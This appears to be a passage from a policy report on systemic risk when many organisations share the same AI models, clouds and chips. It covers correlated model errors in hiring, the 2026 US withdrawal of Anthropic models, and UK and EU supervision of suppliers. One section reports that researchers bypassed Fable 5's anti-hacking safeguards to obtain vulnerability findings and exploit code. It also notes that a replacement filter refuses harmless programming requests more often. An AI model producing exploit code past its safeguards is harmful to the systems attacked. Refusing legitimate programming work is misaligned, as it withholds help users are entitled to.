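Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. The firms would gain from sharing a much better algorithm, which in this example means one that ranks the excellent candidate first more than 76% of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of recruiter accuracy, some somewhat more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. Many standard ranking models meet both conditions, but some do not, and in one common model sharing has no effect.

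The losses in their worked cases are small. With three candidates and two firms, the hires are worth about 4% less in total when both firms use the algorithm. With four candidates and three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) found that the best possible total is at most twice what firms achieve when each pursues its own interest, however many firms and sources of advice there are. This limit holds if the rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If the rankings are badly biased, the loss has no such limit.

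### Five employers and one rejected applicant

An applicant may care less about the average quality of hires than about the chance of being shut out everywhere. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the share of good applicants rejected by all five is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or 0.032%. If all five use the same model with the same settings, it is 20%. Each employer makes exactly as many mistakes as before, so an audit of any one of them would find no difference.

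Most real cases probably fall in between. The formula used earlier for two providers extends to five employers. If each employer wrongly rejects a share *q* = 20% of good applicants, and a share *b* of those rejections comes from a cause common to all five, then the share of good applicants rejected by all five is about *bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)⁵.

| Share of wrongful rejections with a common cause (*b*) | Rejected by all five, per 10,000 good applicants |
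|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 5% | 102 |
| 25% | 501 |
| 100% | 2,000 |

If one in twenty mistakes has a common cause, total exclusion becomes about 30 times as likely. Its likelihood therefore depends heavily on how often different models make the same mistakes.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards to examine how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, and compared how often the two chose the same wrong answer with how often they would have if they had guessed independently.

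| Dataset | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection.

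Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people who had never met would agree on them more often than chance. Errors in the answer key can also inflate agreement, and researchers have found some in MMLU, the question set behind both leaderboards. If two models give the true answer to a question with a wrong key, the test counts this as a shared mistake. If half the questions that both models get "wrong" were of this kind, and the models guessed independently on the rest, they would agree on 50% + 50% × 33%, or 67%, of them without sharing any real weakness. Wrong keys can't explain the results for weaker models, which make many real mistakes, but they might explain part of the rise in agreement among the most accurate ones.

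*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 leading models. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in a mixed set (3.3%) and on 6 of 200 in a harder set (3%). A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of language models predicted only 0.11% and 0.5%. Checking models two at a time can therefore badly underestimate how often they all fail together. The gap remained when the test included only one model from each company. With so few questions, however, a handful of wrong answer keys would change the result considerably.

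*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper's typical range for people, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier research. A fair comparison would need people to answer the same 568 questions, because a surprising outcome on a yes-or-no question makes all the forecasters who answered it look wrong together.

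Other results suggest that some models are less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 62 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.90 for the weaker models, but only 0.12 between the two best, Claude and Gemini. In the forecasting study, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. The studies used different tasks and measured errors differently, so a single figure for how alike two companies' models are makes little sense. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that their overall skill didn't explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. That pattern would not matter to an employer who uses a model to read CVs, because the task has no lettered answers.

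It seems clear that models share more mistakes than independent guessers would, but the size of the effect in real decisions is much less certain. Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring it by having 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those rejected were surely a poor fit for the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure wrongful exclusion.

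### The case for sharing

Shared components also have advantages. When thousands of companies use a package, one of them is likely to notice a flaw, and a single repair fixes it for everyone. If each company wrote its own version, each version would have its own flaws, and nobody would look for many of them. CrowdStrike's customers had outages at the same time in 2024, but they also had security protection that few could have built themselves.

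Serious flaws can go unnoticed even in popular software. One in Log4j, a logging package used throughout the software industry, went undetected from 2013 to 2021. Attackers also have more reason to look for flaws in a popular package, because a single flaw can give them access to many companies' systems. A fix helps only the companies that install it, and those that don't know they have the package will have difficulty doing so.

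The main drawback of using different models is that the alternatives may be worse. Suppose the best model is right 95% of the time and two others are right 80% of the time. Even if their mistakes are completely independent, a majority vote of the three is right only 94.4% of the time, slightly less than the best model alone. If the other two are right 90% of the time, the vote is right 98.1% of the time. Adding models is worthwhile when they are both reasonably accurate and reasonably independent, but the evidence above suggests that accurate models tend to be less independent.

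Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their hiring simulation. Firms did worst when all used one randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. They did best when they used the latest model from each of several companies. These models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random selection, but their greater accuracy made up for it.

They also found that, in a version where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who got a job liked it more when all the firms used the same model. The favoured applicants received several offers and could choose, and the firms they turned down hired somebody else. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times when firms ranked people at random. But an applicant whom the shared model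 underrates gains nothing from these effects, and may never find out why every firm rejected them.

Firms can also keep a shared model and use it differently. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that if every firm interviews the candidates with the highest scores, they all compete for the same people. Total results can improve greatly if firms consider this competition when choosing whom to interview. This costs less than developing a second model, but it can't correct a wrong score.

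### What evidence would decide between them

For software, we would need to compare widely shared packages with rarer ones that do the same job. We would measure how often each causes a serious failure, how long users take to install the repair, and how many organisations fail at the same time. Widely shared packages could easily cause serious failures less often and be repaired sooner, but make more organisations fail at once. As with cloud outages, whether that is acceptable would depend on which services fail.

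In hiring, the most useful figure would be the share of good applicants whom every employer rejects, compared with the share expected if their decisions were independent. No single employer can calculate this. Kim and colleagues note that New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but hardly anyone has studied what happens when several firms use the same or similar ones. A regulator could ask employers which models they use and compare their decisions on the same applicants, without publishing any names.

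Measuring the harm from shared hiring models requires knowing which rejections were wrong, and employers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. A few employers could interview a small random sample of the people their model turned down, using interviewers who did not know the scores. If many of the applicants rejected everywhere did well, that would be strong evidence of harm from shared mistakes. Employers could also randomly assign applicants to either one shared model or several different models. If the different models shut out far fewer good applicants without lowering the quality of the people hired, using several models would be worthwhile. If they shut out nearly as many, employers would do better to improve the best model and let applicants appeal its decisions.

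## Models and chips withdrawn by government order in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers, including Americans, the same day, although the models and the machines running them were working normally. Both were available again on 1 July.

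Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any compulsory licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written for the legal site Lawfare, nevertheless describes the result as a de facto licensing system. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

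### Why Commerce acted, and on what authority

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners to defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed these blocks and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

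In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. They are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed this one and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

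It is doubtful whether export law covers access to a model. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. But a Fable user only sends and receives text, and never sees the file of numbers that makes up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing, because the rules don't treat handing over a finished program as releasing its source code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the program.

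The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. An order in force so briefly can achieve its purpose before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

### Nineteen days without the newest models

The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only way it could comply immediately was to shut everyone out.

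American institutions got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June, Lutnick approved a list of more than 100 companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Allied governments and companies had to wait, although losing the model had weakened their cyber defences too, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone until 1 July.

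What advisers told customers to do is much better documented than what customers did. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that some business software automatically adopts a supplier's latest model, so a company could have depended on Fable 5 without having chosen it. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 remained available and was the easiest replacement. The consultancy Gartner advised companies to choose a substitute for each task rather than rely on automatic switching to older Claude models, and to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality.

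The timing probably limited the harm. Fable 5 was three days old, so most customers' applications had worked with another model the week before. Withdrawing a model after a year would do more damage, because customers would have adapted their instructions and tests to it, and its predecessor might no longer be available.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). OpenAI said this process should not become "the long-term default", the risk consultancy RANE (2026) reported.

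A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Conner argues that the request was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

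From 26 June to 1 July, ordinary customers could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. The companies that make these models compete and may share little equipment, but both are subject to the US government. Customers who subscribed to both companies' services for access to the newest models were therefore exposed to a common-cause failure that no study of data centres would have revealed. The interruption was much milder than an outage because both companies' older models kept running.

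### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government was a customer worried about its supplier's control. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the events from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to require AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

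The supply chain risk label blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk. But government lawyers told a court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. They also said that one of the two laws behind the label would not stop a contractor from using Claude as a general tool to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary from the law firm Wiley.

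It is unclear how many defence systems and contractors relied on Claude. The 180-day limit suggests that the department did not expect to replace it quickly everywhere. The military also reportedly used Claude to help identify targets during its strikes on Iran, which suggests dependence because the strikes began within days of the refusal.

Courts reached opposite rulings under the two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the label was unconstitutional retaliation and rested on an "empty invocation of national security". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA represents technology companies and opposes the second ruling.

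The judges in Washington disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The 2018 law covers attempts to "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that a supplier's motive does not matter, so a company that can restrict how its product works may be a risk even if it does so openly. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant hostile acts carried out by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable becomes a risk.

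The Pentagon reasonably wants to know whether the supplier of a model built into military operations could stop a lawful mission halfway through. But that is a better reason to buy from another supplier than to bar contractors from using the product. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse judged that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

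### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

American export controls had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but Chinese labs could still use them by renting machines in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The licence is for the chip itself, a physical product that export law plainly covers, so the rule seems to avoid much of the legal doubt about whether using a distant computer is an export.

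The United States has argued since 2022 that advanced chips could help China's armed forces. Renting chips abroad would defeat export controls, because a lab can train the same model on a chip in Malaysia as on one in Beijing.

The effect on Chinese AI will probably take months to show. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. With a year between releases instead of the implied six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Its users would be about three months further behind, provided each new model were as good as it would otherwise have been. This is a worst-case forecast from people close to an affected company, and the government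 may grant some licences.

### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave a general account of such power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new member gains most by joining where others already are. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic laws that let it use that authority. The state can then watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

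Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian organisation that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under European rules and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

The theory fits the US government's actions in 2026 unevenly.

| Action | Who lost access | Speed | Duration |
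|---|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customers | Same day | 19 days for most |
| Request on GPT-5.6 | All but selected partners | At launch | 12 days |
| Supply-chain-risk label | Pentagon and its contractors' defence work | Up to 180 days | Continuing |
| Chip rule | Chinese companies renting abroad, without a licence | Probably months | Continuing |

The order to Anthropic shows that a state can cut off a service within hours, but it was far less precise than disconnecting a bank from SWIFT, which knows which bank sends each message. Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities, so it had to cut off Americans too. The chip rule can be more selective because a data centre's operator usually knows which company pays to use its machines, though a customer can hide behind another firm.

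Fable 5 was also a much weaker chokepoint than Nvidia's chips, because most customers could switch to another model the same day. If Moonshot's forecast is right, the company still has no adequate substitute for Nvidia's chips after four years of broad American chip controls.

There is less evidence of the panopticon effect. Before the order, Anthropic had begun storing Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. When Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. It also promised officials earlier access to some future models. These arrangements give the government more information, but they don't show that it reads ordinary users' conversations.

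Farrell and Newman also expected countries that had been cut off, or feared they would be, to look for ways around the hub. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told other leaders that the loss of Fable and Mythos was a warning about relying on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", according to the newsletter The State of AI. These reactions fit the prediction, but speeches are weak evidence that anyone will build a competitive alternative. Many countries also had national AI programmes before June, so it will be hard to tell how much of their later spending the order caused.

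### Security and predictability

The strongest argument for acting quickly is that a government can't undo an attack by restricting the model afterwards. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. The Center for American Progress, though highly critical of the new system, grants that another administration might have acted similarly. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a transparent legal process should govern such decisions.

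Anthropic also disputed the danger. It tested several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 identified. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder an attacker who already had the others. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its test covered only the reported technique. Officials may have worried that someone who had found one way past the safeguards would find a more dangerous one.

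Anthropic fixed the reported weakness with a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also makes the model refuse harmless programming requests more often. The order therefore led to a safety improvement, but it's unclear whether the government needed to shut the model down worldwide to get it.

The greater harm may be uncertainty. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved Mythos users "at any time", and later reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed. A foreign hospital can use past outages to estimate how often a cloud service will fail, but it has almost no basis for estimating how often Washington will withdraw a model. RANE warns that such limits could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. A published rule with clear criteria and a quick appeal would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it,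 because an emergency power has to leave the government some discretion.

### Downloadable models as a fallback

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model if the developer closes, retires it or receives a government order. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control once they publish the weights. That protects users from a withdrawal like the one in June, but it also means nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

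A downloaded model can also help when a hosted model's safeguards get in the way, as Hugging Face found in July.

The user still needs machines, electricity and people who can run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Just holding it takes six accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and handling requests takes more. A company that owns these machines must pay for them even when the fallback is idle. If a company rents them from an American cloud provider, an outage or a US order to the provider could still stop the model.

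For many organisations, a smaller downloaded model is probably the better purchase. It can't do everything the main model does, but it could keep a hospital's records searchable or sort a bank's urgent messages. The organisation would have to choose those tasks and test the model on them beforehand.

Governments can still restrict downloadable models indirectly. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the US government only a narrow path to regulating these models. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint because, although a published model stays available, training its successor still requires them.

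Even a Chinese fallback for American models depends partly on American decisions about chips. Moonshot has published the weights of several Kimi models, which a European company could keep in case the US government withdraws Claude or GPT again. If the chip rule slows Moonshot as much as Moonshot reportedly fears, the European company could keep running the version it has but would wait longer for a better one.

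## How financial supervisors assess dependence on AI and cloud suppliers

A bank can read its own contract with a cloud provider, but it can't see how many other banks depend on the same one. Suppose ten banks run their payments on cloud A, and each plans to move 100 servers' worth of work to cloud B if A fails, but B has room for only 300. An auditor could reasonably approve all ten plans, because each would work if only one bank needed it. In a real outage, seven of the banks would be unable to move their work to B, and only someone who had looked at all the plans together would have noticed the problem beforehand.

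Financial supervisors already look for risks from shared suppliers, because trouble at one bank has often spread to others. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the British financial system, has monitored these risks since 2017 and those from cloud providers specifically since 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). The UK and the EU have since given supervisors some authority over the suppliers. Finance is therefore the most developed example of a sector trying to measure and manage its dependence on shared suppliers.

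### The UK regime

The British rules start with financial firms, which must list their important business services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption they consider acceptable (Shelby, 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*). Each firm must then map everything these services depend on and show that it could stay within the tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. An AI model that supports an important service belongs on this map like any other resource.

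A law passed in 2023 extends supervision to suppliers by letting the Treasury designate them as critical third parties. The Treasury can designate a supplier if it believes that a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. The test is hard to apply without also considering how easily firms could replace the services, although the law does not list this as a separate factor. The failure of a service that every bank could replace within an hour would be unlikely to threaten the system.

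The Treasury normally acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It usually gives the supplier three months to respond and expects to decide within another three. The regulators review the list regularly and can recommend removing a supplier.

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply financial firms with services such as investment software, market data and payment technology (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

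A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules similar to the principles for financial firms, such as prudent conduct, effective risk management and openness with the regulators, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Under the more specific duties described in Thomas's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, suppliers must test how they would cope with serious disruptions, report incidents in stages and assess their own compliance, and the regulators can require a review by an outside expert.

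### The EU regime

Supervisors start with more detailed data under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Every financial firm must keep a register of its contracts for information and communications technology. For services that support critical functions, the register also covers important subcontractors, whether the firm has an exit plan, and how easily it could replace the supplier.

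Three European authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets used these registers to choose which suppliers to oversee, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists the four criteria they applied: how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, whether those customers use the supplier for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

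In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and the telephone company Orange (National Technology, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). Each supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the initial staff at about 30 supervisors, which seems few for 19 companies of this size.

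| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice | Three European supervisory authorities |
| Substitutability | Not listed separately in the law | One of four criteria |
| Suppliers designated | Four in July 2026, five in November 2026 | 19 in November 2025 |
| Stand-alone AI companies among them | None | None |

The European authorities can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the authorities can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. The maximum total is a little under two days' turnover. If a supplier ignores their recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using it. That threat is weakest against the most important suppliers, because carrying it out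 could cause the disruption that supervisors want to prevent.

### Whether to designate an AI company

Neither list includes a company whose main business is AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds, but when the UK regulators announced the first designations, they did not say whether the critical services included AI models. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, supervisors can examine how Amazon keeps the service running, but that gives them no authority over Anthropic's decision to change or retire the model.

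In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate AI as well as cloud providers as critical third parties, according to FIN.'s *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). They also accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of exposing the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm" (Maddock-Jones, *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*). In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank pointed to its regular surveys and to the AI Consortium, a group of outside experts and companies that is studying concentration among model providers.

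The survey that the Bank and the FCA published in 2026 gives both sides some support. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The total number of highly material systems also rose, so the number from outside suppliers must have grown by more than half. But only about 7% of all reported AI systems were highly material, so fewer than 4% were both highly material and from an outside supplier.

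Models also looked less concentrated than clouds in the previous survey, from 2024. The top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, but only 44% of the model providers (FIN., *BoE and FCA report on AI in financial services*). These figures reflect how often firms mentioned a supplier and don't measure how much a firm would lose if that supplier failed. They suggest that supervisors were right to start with the clouds, but are a weak reason to leave AI companies out for long. Forty percent of firms now rate critical third-party dependence as a high or severe concern, and respondents expect that share to reach 63% within three years.

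The Treasury could also act too slowly. More than seven years passed between the Financial Policy Committee's first work on cloud providers and the first designations. Even the normal six-month process is long compared with the time between model releases, so a bank could switch to a different AI company before the Treasury had finished assessing its previous supplier. Supervisors could reduce this problem by collecting data on which models support important services before any company meets the test for designation.

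### What the central banks and the ESRB's scientists conclude

In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, the Bank of England concluded that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability and deepening connections across the system "through common technologies and providers". European Central Bank researchers reached a similar conclusion the same month and called for better data on AI use, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). They also pointed out that two institutions can share a risk even if they use the same technology for different tasks. For example, if one bank used a model to detect fraud and another used it to rate loans, an outage would stop both.

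The most systematic analysis comes from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors the financial system as a whole. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examined whether eleven features of current AI can worsen five established sources of financial crises: liquidity mismatches, common exposures, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes and leverage. They judged that the difficulty of monitoring AI can worsen all five, while concentration among providers and the use of similar models can each worsen four. They note that these counts do not measure the size of each risk, so a feature that worsens one source could be more dangerous than a feature that worsens four.

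To see how losses might spread, supervisors often build a table of what each bank owes every other bank. If bank A owes bank B €2 billion, A's failure could cost B up to that amount. If banks C and D owe each other nothing, the table shows no link between them. But if both use the same faulty model to value property loans, both could suffer large losses in the same week. A stress test based only on debts between banks would miss this risk.

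Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that uniformity in risk management predates AI, because risk managers learn from the same textbooks and buy much of their software from a few companies. Their proposals include adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, strengthening the circuit breakers that pause trading, and giving supervisors more staff and better technology. More capital would help a bank survive losses from a bad model, but it would not restore a payment system after its cloud provider failed.

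### When the service runs but its answers are wrong

Resilience rules mostly deal with services that stop. But Shelby argues that AI systems often fail by giving worse answers while still responding on time, for example because a bank's customers have changed.

Suppose a bank's model decides 10,000 loan applications a month, and its error rate rises from 2% to 5%. The model would make 300 extra mistakes a month, or 1,800 in half a year, with no downtime. A four-hour outage would delay only about 56 applications. If the bank had set its tolerance in hours of downtime, the outage might breach it, but the extra mistakes would not.

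Rules on trustworthy AI, such as the EU's AI Act, cover accuracy, but Shelby argues that they do not solve this problem either. They cover whether a system is fit to rely on, while resilience rules cover whether the service can continue when it is not. A model can pass every fairness and accuracy test and still be impossible for the bank to replace. Shelby recommends setting limits on errors as well as downtime, testing the model regularly on cases with known answers, and deciding in advance when to switch it off.

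Checking for errors is fairly easy when the right answer is known. In 400 decisions, reviewers should find about eight mistakes at the old error rate, usually give or take about three, and about 20 at the new one. With loans, however, the bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. Shelby concedes that checking is even harder with an outside supplier's model. In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built, but only 24% reported it for those they had bought.

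The gap in the rules is probably smaller than Shelby suggests. Shelby notes that a firm may define its tolerance by the extent of a disruption as well as its duration, so a bank can include errors. The PRA also already expects banks to manage the risk of faulty models. Shelby says the practical problem is that different teams handle model quality and service continuity and rarely share their records. That is plausible, but Shelby offers no data on how common it is, and the worked examples are hypothetical.

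### Why insurers can't simply pool the losses

Insurance works well when customers have their losses at different times. An insurer with thousands of customers can predict fairly accurately how many of their houses will burn in a year. But when a shared supplier has an outage, many customers claim at once.

A short formula shows how much this matters. Let *sd* be the standard deviation of one firm's annual loss, a measure of how much the loss varies from year to year. Let *n* be the number of insured firms and *r* the correlation between any two firms' losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. The standard deviation of the average loss is then

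*sd* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*).

If *r* is 0, this shrinks towards zero as the insurer adds customers. If *r* is above 0, it never falls below *sd* × √*r*, however many customers there are.

| Insured firms | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 *sd* | 0.330 *sd* | 0.436 *sd* |
| 100 | 0.100 *sd* | 0.141 *sd* | 0.330 *sd* |
| 1,000 | 0.032 *sd* | 0.105 *sd* | 0.318 *sd* |
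| 10,000 | 0.010 *sd* | 0.100 *sd* | 0.316 *sd* |

With 1,000 firms and a correlation of just 0.1 between their losses, the average loss varies about ten times as much as it would if they were independent. The insurer is only about as well diversified as one with ten independent customers.

Suppose each of the 1,000 firms expects to lose $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $5 million. The insurer expects to pay $1 billion a year whether or not the losses are correlated. To cover a year two standard deviations worse than average, it needs about $320 million extra if the losses are independent and $3.2 billion extra if the correlation between firms' losses is 0.1. Holding that much capital is expensive, so the insurer will raise its prices or limit what it covers. The formula also understates the danger, because losses from shared suppliers tend to be small in most years and very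 large in a few.

Insurance may cover little of the loss from an event like the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion, and expected insurers to pay between 10% and 20% of this. Parametrix attributed the gap to low policy limits and to the large initial losses that big companies agree to bear themselves. Insurers have good reason to keep limits low when many customers could claim at once, but some companies may simply have chosen less cover to get a cheaper policy.

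Insurers can pass some of the risk on to investors or to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. This spreads the loss over more capital but does not make the claims less correlated. An insurer could also charge less to customers that use different suppliers, if it knew who those suppliers were. Like supervisors, insurers have trouble identifying them, and they have less power to demand the information.

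### Suppliers behind the suppliers

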